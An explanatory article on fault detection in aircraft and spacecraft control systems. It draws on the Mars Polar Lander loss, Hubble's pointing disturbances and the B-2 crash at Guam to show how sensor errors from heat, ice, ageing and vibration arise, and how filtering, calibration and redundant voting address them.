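# How control systems tell real changes of state from sensor and hardware errors

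## What a controller knows about the vehicle, and why a reading can mislead it

Fault detection is the part of control engineering that distinguishes real changes in a machine from errors in the hardware that measures it. An automatic controller on an aircraft or spacecraft relies on sensor readings. These normally follow the vehicle's state, the quantities that describe what it is doing, such as its attitude (which way it points), rotation rate, airspeed and altitude. But heat, ice, ageing, vibration or a corrupted computer can also change a reading while the vehicle's state stays the same. Such a change is an artefact, and the defect in the sensor, actuator or computer that produces it is a fault. A controller that responds to an artefact as if it were a real change can endanger a sound vehicle.

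### Mars Polar Lander

Even a sensor that reads only on or off can mislead a controller, as probably happened on NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and turned to the attitude needed to enter the atmosphere. This pointed its antenna away from Earth, so the signal stopped as planned, but it never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme for NASA, appointed a review board. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board concluded that the lander was probably lost because its descent engines shut down early, after the computer recorded the jolt of the unfolding legs as touchdown.

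Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground, signalling the computer to stop the engines. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could switch a sensor on for a moment. The computer read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two "on" readings in a row as touchdown. As a safeguard, the engineers had written in the system requirements that the computer was not to use touchdown data until the radar measured a height of 40 metres.

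Later in the report, under the page heading *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the board's software reviewers describe what happened to that safeguard (Deep Space 2 was a pair of small probes that travelled with the lander). Leg deployment ended 4 minutes 13 seconds after entry. If the jolt gave two "on" readings, the program set a touchdown flag for that leg and never cleared it. About a minute later, at a height of 40 metres, the program checked each sensor for a false signal. By then the jolt had died away, so the sensor correctly read "off" and passed as healthy. The check tested only the current reading and not the stored flag, so all three conditions for cutting the engines were now met: the touchdown flag was set, the sensor was marked healthy, and the program was permitted to act.

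A Mars lander that loses thrust at 40 metres while descending at 13 metres per second hits the ground at about 21.6 metres per second, compared with a planned landing speed of 2.4. The impact speed is √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), where 3.7 is Martian gravity in metres per second squared. The report gives it as 22 metres per second in one place and about 20 in another.

The board had strong evidence from leg tests for one half of this account, but thin evidence for the other. Across many deployments of a development unit and the flight legs, the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A pulse always covers two readings if it lasts 20 milliseconds or more, and never does if it lasts under 10. In between, it depends on timing (a 16-millisecond pulse would cover two readings about 60% of the time). Engineers then unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for 2001, twice in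 a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The pulses lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. Either test would have ended in an early shutdown. The board thought it almost certain that, on Mars, at least one leg had set its flag.

It is much less certain that the lander reached 40 metres in working order, because it sent no telemetry during the descent. The board listed 33 ways the lander could have failed and classed seven as plausible, including a heat shield punctured by a micrometeoroid and a loss of control from shifting propellant. It saw "little doubt" about the engine shutdown but could not rule out the rest. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, the witness likewise said that the evidence was compelling but that no flight data corroborated it.

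Later work made one of the rival explanations more plausible. The board had considered whether the radar might mistake the jettisoned heat shield for the ground, but found no evidence for this. NASA later built its Phoenix lander largely from the 2001 hardware. Goldstein (2013), in *Working with a Team of Zealots & Skeptics*, recalls that his Phoenix team inherited 42 corrective actions from the reviews of the 1999 loss and then found over a dozen further problems with the landing system. NASA's *Intense Testing Paved Phoenix Road to Mars* (2008) reports that one of these problems was that the radar could confuse the falling heat shield with the ground, and that the mission's chief engineer considered failure guaranteed if this happened in flight. If something similar happened in 1999, the lander was doomed before the touchdown flag mattered. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that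 the engines very probably stopped at 40 metres if the descent was normal until then. Scientific American's *Mars Polar Lander wreck may be hidden in plain sight* reports that, ten years after the loss, nobody had found a wreck that might settle the question.

The software error is certain, and engineers missed several chances to find it. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Programmers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later without the sensor's engineer, and nobody mentioned the signal. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring mistake disconnected the sensors from the test. They fixed the wiring and did not repeat the deployment. Before the landing, a team of senior JPL engineers listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the manufacturer's account of the software reassured them. The error was finally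 found when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed a "touchdown" button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

In tests, the software correctly handled a sensor that failed permanently "on", but the programmers had not tested it with a sensor that briefly gave a wrong reading and then recovered.

### The feedback loop

Most controllers run continuously, and in them an error does more than trigger one bad command. The arrangement is a feedback loop with five parts:

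- The state, which is what the vehicle is really doing.
- The sensors, which turn parts of the state into numbers.
- The estimator, an algorithm that combines those numbers with a model of the vehicle to infer the state. (The Kalman filter is the best-known example. Simple controllers skip this step and use the raw reading.)
- The control law, the rule that turns the estimate and the pilot's commands into control-surface movements.
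- The actuators, which move the surfaces and so change the state, which closes the loop.

A controller calculates its commands to the actuators from sensor readings, so a wrong reading can make it move a control surface the wrong way even when its arithmetic is correct.

A stability augmentation system is one of the simplest such loops on an aircraft. It moves the control surfaces in response to measured motion, in order to damp or stabilise the aircraft, and it does so on top of whatever the pilot is doing. Take a pitch damper. A gust pushes the nose up, and many aircraft left to themselves will nod up and down for a while before they settle. A rate gyro measures how fast the nose is rising or falling, and the damper moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft) to oppose that rotation:

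elevator angle = K × measured pitch rate

Here a positive elevator angle pushes the nose down. Suppose that K is 0.5, so that each degree per second of nose-up rotation produces half a degree of elevator. Suppose also that the aircraft's own aerodynamics slow the rotation by 1 degree per second, every second, for each degree per second of rate, and that each degree of elevator contributes another 2 degrees per second, every second. (All these values are illustrative, and the model leaves out everything except rotation.) Then

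rate of change of pitch rate = −1 × pitch rate − 2 × elevator angle

Without the damper, if a gust starts the nose rising at 4 degrees per second, the rotation slows to about 37% of that rate after one second. With the damper, the elevator starts at 2 degrees and the rotation takes half as long to die down. This faster decay is the damper's only effect, and it makes an aircraft much more pleasant to fly.

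### A gyro that is slightly wrong

The gyro can have a bias, which is a constant offset in its reading. If the bias is 0.01 degrees per second, the gyro reads 0.01 even when the aircraft is flying level and not rotating. The damper still multiplies the reading by 0.5, so the elevator moves by 0.005 degrees.

The aircraft responds correctly to the elevator, and its nose begins to fall. In the model above, it settles at a real nose-down rotation of 0.005 degrees per second, while the gyro reads +0.005. The loop has turned half of the measurement error into motion. With a gain ten times higher, the nose falls at about 0.009 degrees per second and the gyro reads less than 0.001. Raising the gain therefore brings the reading closer to zero and the aircraft's real rotation closer to the full size of the error.

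These numbers are far too small to matter for a damper, and a pilot would trim out their effect without noticing. Only a gross fault, such as a false reading of 5 degrees per second, would move the elevator by a worrying 2.5 degrees.

The same 0.01 matters a great deal once a computer uses the gyro to work out attitude. To get an angle from a rate, the computer adds up the rate over time, and it adds up the bias along with it:

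attitude error = bias × elapsed time

After one minute the error is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 degrees, and after an hour it is 0.01 × 3600 = 36 degrees. An autopilot that used only this computed attitude to hold the aircraft level would have the nose 0.6 degrees too low after a minute. After an hour it would be commanding a 36-degree dive while the computed attitude still read zero. To prevent this, practical systems keep correcting the gyro's sum with something else, such as accelerometers that sense the direction of gravity.

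A drift is an offset that changes slowly. Here a constant bias in the rate produced a drift in the attitude, so the same error can appear as a bias or a drift depending on where in the loop an engineer looks.

### One reading, two unknowns

Suppose the gyro reads 0.01 degrees per second. The aircraft may be rotating at 0.01 with a perfect gyro, or standing still with a biased one, or rotating at 0.03 with an error of −0.02. In each case

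reading = true value + error

and the sum is the same. It is one equation with two unknowns, and no processing of that reading alone can split it. A faster computer does not help, and neither does a more precise display of the number. Recording the reading for longer does not help by itself either, because any record of readings fits a changing vehicle with a perfect sensor just as well as it fits a steady vehicle with a changing error. Something has to come from outside: a second sensor, a model of how the vehicle can move, or knowledge of how errors behave over time.

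The search for Mars Polar Lander shows how a second measurement can expose an error. In images that the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor took in January 2000, the camera team later picked out a bright mark that resembled a parachute and a small pale spot that could have been the lander. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005) explains that the orbiter photographed the same place again in September 2005, in nearly identical light. The "parachute" turned out to be the sunlit side of a small hill, and the "lander" had vanished because it was a single, unusually noisy pixel. A pixel's brightness is also a true value plus an error, and the comparison worked because the noise changed between pictures while the ground stayed the same. If an error had appeared in both pictures, it would have looked like a real object.

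A model would have been enough to reject the lander's false leg-sensor readings, because a spacecraft hanging from a parachute is not standing on the ground. The unimplemented safeguard was a crude version of that reasoning. In general, a model helps only where an error and a real motion would affect the measurements differently.

Knowledge of how errors behave over time is easier to use and can be surprisingly effective. Yaw dampers, which reduce side-to-side oscillation as the pitch damper reduces nodding, commonly pass the gyro signal through a washout filter. This filter lets quick changes through and makes any constant input fade away; with a time constant of 4 seconds, about 5% of it remains after 12 seconds. The filter's main purpose is to stop the damper from opposing a steady turn, but it also removes a constant gyro bias. It discards both without telling them apart, which works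 for a damper because it only needs the oscillation. A computer that calculates the aircraft's heading needs to remove the bias and keep the turn.

### Two opposite mistakes

A controller can go wrong by acting on an artefact or by rejecting a real change. The first error is usually called a missed fault, because the system treats a faulty reading as sound, and the second a false alarm, because it treats a sound reading as faulty. On Mars Polar Lander, a missed fault led to an engine shutdown in mid-air. The opposite error would have been to ignore a real touchdown and leave the engines firing on the ground, which JPL also listed as a possible failure.

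Making one mistake rarer tends to make the other more likely, or at least to cost time. The lander's two-reading rule was an attempt to filter out brief errors, and it was simply too short. A 33-millisecond pulse can cover at most four readings, so a rule of five in a row would have rejected it. The price would have been another 30 milliseconds of thrust after a real landing, which seems a bargain. An aircraft that is unstable without its controller has less time to spare. If a disturbance doubles every quarter of a second, a controller that waits one second to be sure that the motion is real will face a disturbance sixteen times as large. (For the lander there was an even cheaper remedy, and the engineers of the 2001 mission adopted it: one line of code that clears the flag on every cycle.)

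Detection establishes that something is faulty, and isolation establishes which component it is. If two gyros disagree by 5 degrees per second, the system can detect a fault but cannot tell from the difference alone which gyro to switch off. A third gyro that agrees with one of them allows isolation, provided that only one gyro is wrong. Using several sensors or computers for the same job so that the system can compare their outputs is called hardware redundancy. Analytical redundancy replaces the extra gyro with a calculation. The computer predicts the pitch rate from other sensors and a model of the aircraft, then compares the prediction with the gyro's reading. The difference is called the residual.

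Mars Polar Lander did not compare the signals from its three leg sensors, so any one of them could stop the engines. This protects against a dead sensor at touchdown, but it also means that a false signal from any of the three can stop the engines too early. Requiring two of the three sensors to agree might not have prevented this. In the first vacuum-chamber test, only one leg gave a pulse that the software would have accepted, so a two-out-of-three rule would have kept the engines running. In the second test, two legs did, so the same rule would have stopped them. The legs had all unfolded with the same kind of jolt, and sensors that share a cause of error can give the same wrong reading. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

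## How heat, ice, ageing and vibration produce false readings

The error in a sensor reading has three parts, and each needs a different remedy. Engineers commonly write them as

y = (1 + s)x + b(T, t) + n

where x is the true value and y is the reading. The scale-factor error s makes the reading too large or too small in proportion to the true value. The bias b is an offset that depends on the temperature T and the time t. The noise n is random scatter that changes from one reading to the next.

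Averaging reduces only the noise. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the mean of 100 readings has a tenth of the scatter of a single reading but the same bias. A scale-factor error vanishes when the quantity being measured is zero, so a gyro can pass every test while stationary on a bench and then give a wrong reading in a turn.

The physical causes differ from sensor to sensor:

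| Sensor | Scale-factor error | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate gyro | A 1% error turns a 90-degree turn into 90.9 degrees | Heat or ageing gives a reading without rotation | Electronic noise, engine vibration |
| Accelerometer | Sensitivity changes as the parts warm | A mounting tilted by 1 degree picks up 0.17 m/s² of gravity | Engine vibration |
| Pressure sensor | The diaphragm softens or stiffens with temperature | Moisture or heat shifts the zero point | Turbulence at the opening |
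| Angle-of-attack vane | Air curves around the fuselage, so the vane turns more or less than the true angle | A crooked mounting or a bent vane | Gusts, flutter of the vane |

The same cause can also produce more than one kind of error. Strong vibration mostly adds noise, but if a sensor responds slightly more to a push than to a pull, its response to the vibration doesn't average to zero, which adds a bias to the readings.

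Temperature is often the most troublesome cause because it can change within minutes. A small silicon gyro contains a tiny vibrating mass, and the chip measures how far rotation pushes it sideways. Heat changes the stiffness of the silicon and strains the package around it, which can shift the mass without any rotation. If the gyro's bias (its reading when it is not rotating) changes by 0.01 degrees per second for each degree Celsius, a plausible figure for a cheap gyro, then warming by 20 °C after take-off makes it read 0.2 degrees per second in steady flight. An attitude computed from that gyro alone is wrong by 12 degrees after a minute. A navigation-grade gyro, the kind an airliner uses to navigate without outside signals, has a bias of around 0.01 degrees per *hour*.

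Ageing also changes the bias, but much more slowly. Springs relax, adhesives creep and seals leak, so the factory's measurement of the bias gradually goes out of date.

Gravity can make a scale-factor error look like a bias. *Stability augmentation system for relaxed static stability aircraft*, Osder's patent for the autopilot maker Sperry Rand, proposes measuring pitch with two accelerometers, one towards the nose and one towards the tail. When the nose starts to rise, their accelerations differ, and the difference divided by the distance between them gives the angular acceleration. A computer integrates this twice to get the pitch attitude. But both accelerometers also measure gravity. If they are 10 metres apart and their scale factors differ by 0.1%, their readings differ by 0.0098 m/s² in level flight, which the computer processes as an angular acceleration of 0.056 degrees per second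 squared. The error in pitch attitude reaches 2.8 degrees after ten seconds and about 100 degrees after a minute. Osder notes that designers had therefore used such accelerometers only to damp quick motions.

### Heat that bends the structure

A working sensor can give the wrong attitude for a spacecraft if heat bends the structure that holds the sensor. Most spacecraft carry star trackers, cameras that work out which way they are pointing from the pattern of stars. The onboard computer calculates the spacecraft's attitude from the tracker's, using a fixed angle between the tracker and the rest of the spacecraft. When the Sun warms one side of the structure, that side expands and the structure bends. This turns the tracker, and the computer registers a rotation that the rest of the spacecraft did not make.

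An aluminium beam 1 metre long and 20 centimetres deep bends by about 0.007 degrees from end to end when one face is only 1 °C warmer than the other.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Insight-HXMT on-orbit thermal control status and thermal deformation impact analysis*, measured this kind of bending on a Chinese X-ray satellite with two star trackers on one supporting structure. On a rigid structure, the angle between the trackers would stay the same however the satellite turned, but it varied by about 0.3 arcminutes (0.005 degrees) over each 94-minute orbit, in step with the temperature. If the variation is roughly a sine wave and a computer treated all of it as rotation, the false rate would peak at about 0.01 degrees per hour. Spacecraft rely on star trackers to correct their gyros, and this error is as large as the entire bias of a navigation-grade gyro.

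The constant part of the distortion can be much larger, but it is easier to remove. Zhang and colleagues calculated that in hot conditions the axis of one low-energy detector would lie up to 8.66 arcminutes from that of the central star tracker, but would move by less than 0.7 arcminutes during an orbit. The team scanned the Crab nebula, a bright X-ray source, to find where each telescope pointed. After they corrected for the offsets, the remaining thermal effect on the images was negligible. They could not have made this correction with thermometers alone, because bending depends on the whole pattern of temperatures across the structure, and the 11 thermometers on the supporting plate were too few to reconstruct it.

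This kind of correction works only if the distortion stays constant afterwards. *Far-Ultraviolet Performance of the Berkeley Spectrograph During the ORFEUS-SPAS II Mission* describes a spacecraft carrying an ultraviolet telescope that spent a period in an attitude that heated it unevenly. A large offset developed between the telescope and the star tracker. When observations resumed, the telescope missed some of its targets, and the operators had to keep revising the alignment as the structure cooled.

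When heating follows a regular cycle, engineers can use that regularity to deal with the errors it causes. *Proposal of a Geometric Calibration Method Using Sparse Recovery* models the pointing error of an orbiting camera as a constant plus a set of sine waves, because the main thermal cycle lasts exactly one orbit. A geostationary satellite heats and cools over about a day. A test in *On-Orbit Geometric Calibration from the Relative Motion of Stars for Geostationary Cameras* therefore used only data from 11:25 to 11:45 on 20 consecutive days, when the camera would have bent in much the same way each time. Algorithms can also estimate a misalignment in flight. In the simulations of *Compensating Star-Trackers Misalignments with Adaptive Multi-Model Estimation* (2026), the error fell from about 2 degrees to a few ten-thousandths of a degree, roughly a tenth of the Chinese satellite's swing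 on every orbit.

Stiff, stable materials reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The FUSE ultraviolet satellite had a carbon-fibre structure that hardly expands, but *On-Orbit Performance of the Far Ultraviolet Spectroscopic Explorer (FUSE) Satellite* reports that the satellite's mirrors and gratings rotated more than expected.

### Hubble's solar arrays

The same cycle of sunlight and shadow can also move a spacecraft for real. Within several orbits of the Hubble Space Telescope's release in April 1990, its controllers noticed large disturbances in the pointing system, worst when the telescope entered or left the Earth's shadow. Foster, Tinker and colleagues (1995), in *Solar-Array-Induced Disturbance of the Hubble Space Telescope Pointing System*, give the measurements. Hubble was supposed to hold its aim to within 0.007 arcseconds. At each crossing it swung by 0.1 to 0.2 arcseconds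 for three to five minutes, or 14 to 29 times the limit. (Elsewhere the paper puts the excess at two to three orders of magnitude, which is hard to square with these figures.)

The timing suggested that heat was the cause, but not whether the telescope was moving or its gyros were misreading. Investigators learned more from the frequency of the oscillations, which the gyros recorded mainly near 0.1 and 0.6 cycles per second. They compared this with every onboard mechanism that might be responsible. The data recorders shook the telescope mostly at 1.4 cycles per second. The fine guidance sensors produced no vibration below 1 cycle per second, and the disturbance continued when they were off. Joints that slip as they warm up would have put most of their energy between 50 and 100 cycles per second. The motion of the solar arrays matched the recorded frequencies. Each array had long, thin steel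 booms that bent as they heated and cooled. Friction in the mechanism held back some of this movement, and the stored energy then escaped in jerks that set the arrays swinging.

Engineers first changed Hubble's control algorithm to reduce the disturbance. *Hubble Space Telescope Bi-Stem Thermal Shield Analyses* explains that astronauts replaced the solar arrays during the first servicing mission, and that the new arrays had bellows-shaped shields of aluminised Teflon around their booms. With the new arrays and the improved algorithm, the disturbance fell to a satisfactory level. Replacing the arrays would not have removed an artefact in the gyros, so the improvement is good evidence that the motion was real, although the change of algorithm makes this slightly less certain.

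The same arrays also gave what was probably a false reading. While the second array was unrolling, its motor cut out twice because a sensor indicated the wrong tension in one of the solar-cell blankets. A visual check showed the tension was normal, so the controllers bypassed the tension test and finished unrolling the array. Foster and colleagues trace the stoppages to an intermittent break in the sensor's circuit. The sensor kept giving erratic readings that changed between sunlight and shadow, just as the real shaking did. But the other blanket on that array showed no matching change in tension, and they conclude that the cause may have been electrical.

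### Blocked tubes and frozen vanes

Aircraft measure airspeed by comparing two pressures. A pitot tube faces forwards, and the oncoming air stops inside it, which raises the pressure there. A static port, usually a small hole in the side of the fuselage, measures the undisturbed pressure of the surrounding air. At moderate speeds

airspeed = √(2 × (pitot pressure − static pressure) / air density)

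The effect of ice on a pitot tube's reading depends on where the ice forms. Most pitot tubes have a small drain hole. If ice blocks the mouth but not the drain, the pressure in the tube drops to the static value and the indicated airspeed falls towards zero. If ice blocks both, the tube traps the pressure inside, and the indicated airspeed stays constant in level flight even if the aircraft speeds up or slows down.

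A sealed tube is more dangerous in a climb. Suppose the tube freezes shut while the aircraft is flying at 100 metres per second near sea level, and the aircraft then climbs 500 metres at the same speed. The static pressure falls by about 5,900 pascals while the trapped pressure stays the same, so the indicated airspeed rises to about 140 metres per second. An autopilot that controls speed with the elevator would raise the nose to slow the aircraft. The aircraft would then climb faster, the reading would rise further, and the real airspeed would fall towards a stall.

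A false airspeed reading also affects controllers that do not regulate speed. For a given deflection, a control surface produces more force at higher airspeed, so many control laws reduce their gain as airspeed rises. If the reading is wrong, the computer uses the wrong gain and its commands are too strong or too weak.

An angle-of-attack vane is a small wing that pivots to line up with the airflow, like a weathervane. When ice locks the pivot, the vane stays at its last angle. In the error model, this is a scale-factor error of −1, which cancels the true value, plus a bias equal to the angle at which the vane froze. If the vane freezes at 3 degrees in cruise, its reading is correct at first, but it stays at 3 degrees when the aircraft slows down and the true angle rises to 12. If two vanes freeze at the same angle, their readings still agree.

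The usual protection is an electric heater, provided that the crew knows whether there is one. Before the loss of the X-31, an experimental jet, engineers replaced its heated air-data probe with an unheated one that was prone to icing. NASA's case study records that the heating switch stayed in the cockpit without a label to mark it as inoperative, and that most of the test team did not know this. (Ice in the pitot tubes also began the sequence that destroyed Air France flight 447 in 2009.)

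### The B-2 crash at Guam

On 23 February 2008, a correctly working heater contributed to the crash of a B-2, an American stealth bomber, because a technician had calibrated the aircraft's pressure sensors while they were damp. The B-2's computers calculate airspeed, altitude and angle of attack using data from these sensors, which sit flush with the skin and replace a protruding pitot tube. *The Unknown Known*, a NASA safety briefing (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), describes the sequence of events based on the findings of the Air Force's accident board.

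At about 9:30 that morning the crew's checks brought up a message asking for an air-data calibration. A technician followed the published procedure, and three of the 24 sensors accepted a correction. All three had moisture in them. If the moisture adds an error d to the true pressure x, the calibration subtracts d:

damp sensor: (x + d) − d = x

The readings were now right and the message disappeared. An hour later the crew taxied out and switched on the heating, as their checklist required. The sensors dried, so the moisture error vanished, but the correction remained:

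dry sensor: x − d

The three sensors began giving false readings only when they were in better condition than they had been all morning. The system gave no error message because it had switched from maintenance mode to flight mode.

The altimeter now read 136 feet above the airfield's true elevation. The crew did not notice because no sign on the runway gave its elevation. The indicated airspeed was 12 knots too high. The two errors are fairly consistent with each other. Near sea level, 136 feet corresponds to a pressure difference of about 500 pascals. An ordinary pitot system that measured static pressure 500 pascals too low would indicate about 141 knots at a true speed of 130. This is only a rough check, because the B-2 calculates both values from many sensors. In press accounts of the board's findings, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem* gives the true speed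 as 130 knots, and Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash* gives the speed on the pilots' display as 140.

During the take-off run, an amber air-data caution light came on. The crew saw that they had passed 100 knots, the highest speed at which they could still decide to stop. The light went out after several seconds, and they continued. As the aircraft left the ground, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack, which would mean air was striking the wing from above, and pitched the nose up to about 30 degrees in response. The bomber reached about 80 feet, stalled and rolled to the left. Both pilots ejected when the left wingtip touched the ground.

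The technician had done nothing wrong. Hague (2009), a maintainer who watched the crash, writes in *Don't let lessons learned become lessons lost* that the fault lay in the written procedure. In 2006, also at Guam, contractor engineers had recommended drying the sensors with the heater before calibrating them. Some technicians learned to do this and it worked, but nobody added it to the manual. O'Connor and Lloyd report that people regarded the calibration as a harmless adjustment to the altimeter. To learn what else depended on the calibration, the board had to find designers who had left the B-2 programme more than ten years earlier.

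### Vibration that looks like rotation

An aircraft in flight bends slightly, and a gyro cannot distinguish this bending from a rotation of the whole aircraft. Picture the fuselage as a long beam that flexes up and down at its natural frequency. At most points along the beam the floor tilts back and forth as it flexes, and a gyro bolted to the floor measures that tilting:

gyro reading = rotation rate of the whole aircraft + tilting rate of the floor at the gyro

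Because the gyro measures a rate, a quick vibration has a large effect even if the bending is tiny. If the floor tilts by 0.02 degrees each way, five times a second, the rate peaks at 2π × 5 × 0.02 = 0.63 degrees per second. The pitch damper in the earlier example, with its gain of 0.5, would then swing the elevator by 0.31 degrees each way at the same frequency, in response to floor vibration rather than pitching of the aircraft.

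The elevator sits at the end of the same beam, so its movement pushes on the tail and can bend the fuselage further. If the push opposes the bending motion, the damper reduces the vibration. But if the computer and actuator delay the push by half a cycle, it adds to the motion, the gyro signal grows, and the elevator moves further still. At five cycles per second, half a cycle is a tenth of a second. If each cycle is 10% larger than the one before, the vibration grows about elevenfold in five seconds.

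Feedback loops have amplified oscillations in flight. McRuer and Johnston (1975), in *Flight Control Systems Properties and Problems*, a NASA-sponsored review of two decades of trouble with such systems, list the Q-2 target drone of the mid-1950s, which swayed and rolled significantly and almost continuously when its autopilot was on. The whole drone oscillated, not just its structure, but the mechanism is similar: a feedback loop acts with the wrong timing on a motion that dies away slowly by itself. The causes and cures of the problem were in widely available reports by the late 1950s, but McRuer and Johnston complain that new teams kept encountering it.

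Maly, Anandakrishnan and colleagues describe the Hubble telescope's third set of solar arrays, rigid panels meant to cause less shaking. When engineers analysed the original design, they found that the panels' bending would have violated the stability margins of the pointing system (the amounts of extra gain or delay that a control loop can take before its oscillations grow).

One remedy is to mount the rate gyro where the flexing beam moves up and down the most, because the beam doesn't tilt there and the gyro picks up none of that bending. This works for one pattern of bending at a time, and the best position can shift as the aircraft burns fuel. Other designers want the gyro to pick up the bending. Osder, in *Augmented washout circuit for use in automatic pilots*, puts the gyro where it will measure the fuselage's flexing properly and uses a separate branch of the circuit to damp that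 flexing.

### What each correction removes

Every correction for these errors can remove some real motion too, because the reading contains only their sum.

**Temperature calibration** is the most direct correction. Engineers put the sensor in a chamber, hold it still or turn it at a known rate, and record its output at many temperatures. They fit a curve such as

b(T) = b₀ + b₁(T − T₀) + b₂(T − T₀)²

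and the computer subtracts the result in flight. In principle no real motion is lost. In practice the calibration removes anything that was present at the time, whether or not it was an error. A gyro at rest on a bench is turning with the Earth, at up to 15 degrees per hour depending on how it is mounted. An engineer who zeroes a navigation-grade gyro without allowing for this subtracts a real rotation as much as 1,500 times larger than the gyro's own bias.

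A temperature correction fitted to flight data can also remove real motion, because the vehicle's motion can change the temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that the temperature of one detector on the Chinese X-ray satellite depended mainly on where the satellite was pointing. If engineers fitted attitude readings to temperature alone on such a satellite, they would mistake some of its real turns for thermal error.

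Osder's system with two accelerometers calibrates itself on the ground before each flight. Over about ten seconds, it adjusts a correction until the computed pitch matches that of a gyroscope that tracks the vertical, then stores the correction for the whole flight. As with the B-2's calibration, the correction becomes wrong if the error changes after take-off. The system also takes the aircraft's attitude on the ground as its zero, so if the aircraft is parked with its nose 1 degree high, every later reading is 1 degree too low.

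**A notch filter** blocks a narrow band of frequencies around the one at which the structure bends, and lets the rest through. A real rotation of the aircraft at that frequency disappears as well. This is usually acceptable, because a large aircraft cannot pitch up and down five times a second. (A notch at 0.1 cycles per second in Hubble's gyro signals would have been a bad idea, since it would have hidden a real movement of the telescope.)

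The greater cost is delay at lower frequencies. A typical notch multiplies the signal by

(s² + 2ζ₁ωs + ω²) / (s² + 2ζ₂ωs + ω²)

where s is now the frequency variable of control theory and not the scale-factor error, ω is the frequency to block, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ set the depth and width. With ω at 5 cycles per second, ζ₁ = 0.05 and ζ₂ = 0.5, a tenth of the vibration gets through. A real oscillation at 1 cycle per second keeps 98% of its size but arrives about 30 milliseconds late. For an aircraft that is unstable without its controller, that may be too much. A narrower notch costs less delay, but it misses the vibration if the bending frequency moves as fuel burns off.

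**A washout filter** discards a steady turn along with a steady bias, which suits a yaw damper. In pitch it is more awkward, because a pitch gyro also responds to a banked turn. Osder gives the rate that a gyro fixed to the aircraft measures as

q = (rate of change of pitch attitude) × cos φ + (g / V) × sin φ × tan φ

where φ is the bank angle, V the airspeed and g the acceleration of gravity. In a level turn at 200 metres per second with 30 degrees of bank, the pitch attitude is constant, but the second term comes to 0.81 degrees per second. This is a real rotation and the gyro measures it correctly. The autopilot nevertheless treats it as a rising nose and commands the nose down. Fighter pilots put up with this by pulling back on the stick, but Osder considered it unacceptable in an airliner that spends its cruise on autopilot.

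A washout filter makes this unwanted term fade, but it does the same to the signal from a slow, steady rise of the nose. At 0.1 degrees per second, the nose rises 6 degrees in a minute, by which time the filtered signal has fallen almost to zero.

**A complementary filter** gets the slow motion back from a second sensor. Osder's circuit combines the gyro with the pitch rate calculated from a platform that stays level with respect to the Earth:

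output = (τs × gyro rate + platform rate) / (τs + 1)

The output follows the gyro for changes much faster than the time constant τ and the platform for slower ones. In the banked turn the platform's pitch rate is zero, so the false nose-up signal fades. If the nose really is rising steadily with the wings level, both sensors measure the motion and it remains in the output.

The same arrangement limits the drift of a computed attitude. A gyro bias of 0.01 degrees per second would otherwise produce an error of 36 degrees after an hour. Here the error settles at bias × τ, which is 0.1 degrees for a time constant τ of 10 seconds.

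However, the slow part of the output can be no more accurate than the slower sensor. Small drones often find the vertical with an accelerometer, which measures gravity and the drone's own acceleration together. If the drone speeds up at 2 metres per second squared, the apparent vertical tilts by 11.5 degrees. After ten seconds of this, a filter with a 10-second time constant has moved its attitude estimate by about 7 degrees, although the drone has stayed level and its gyro has correctly read zero throughout. A longer time constant would make the estimate drift more slowly towards the false vertical, but it would also let the gyro's bias build up to a larger error.

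## Comparing redundant sensors and voting

Calibration and filtering correct the errors that engineers expected, and redundant hardware is the usual protection against other errors. *A Fail-Operative Stability Augmentation System with Self-Test Capability* (Moreines, Sellite and Kirchhein, 1965) describes an early example, a yaw damper for the C-141 military transport with three sets of sensors and a majority vote built from logic gates. The paper shows that redundancy made a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface to the end of its travel, less likely by several orders of magnitude. Such an improvement shrinks quickly if the sensors can fail together.

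### How a three-sensor voter works

Suppose an aircraft has three angle-of-attack vanes, and a computer reads each of them 50 times a second. The true angle is 5 degrees. Two vanes work and read 4.9 and 5.1 degrees. The third is broken and reads 21.0 degrees.

The computer first lines the readings up in time. If the nose is rising at 10 degrees per second and one reading is 50 milliseconds older than another, two perfect vanes will differ by half a degree. The computer can avoid this by sampling all the sensors on one clock, or by timestamping each reading and projecting the older ones forward. It may also correct for position, because vanes on the left and right of the nose read differently when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. The voter has to tolerate any remaining difference.

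The computer then selects the middle value, 5.1 degrees. The mean would be 10.3, so one broken vane would have doubled the angle that the control law uses. When only one of three sensors is wrong, the middle value always lies between the two correct readings or equals one of them. Here the middle value would still be 5.1 if the broken vane read 2,100 degrees. Selecting it protects the control law starting with the first bad sample, before the computer has established that anything is broken.

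The computer finds the broken vane by comparing each reading with the middle value. The differences here are 0.2, 0 and 15.9 degrees. With an illustrative threshold of 3 degrees, only the third vane fails the comparison.

A single failed comparison could come from a gust or a corrupted message, so a persistence counter adds one for every sample beyond the threshold, and the voter acts only when the count reaches a limit. At 50 samples a second, a limit of 25 makes the voter wait half a second. This delay does little harm because middle-value selection keeps the false reading out of the control law. The two-reading rule on Mars Polar Lander was a persistence counter with a limit of two.

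The counter also needs a rule for good samples. If one good sample resets it to zero, a vane that gives 20 bad readings, then a good one, then 20 more bad ones will never reach 25. If a good sample only subtracts one, the same vane reaches the limit on the 27th sample. (Intermittent faults are a serious problem in practice: Qantas flight 72 pitched down in 2008 after false spikes in angle-of-attack data got past its computers' checks.)

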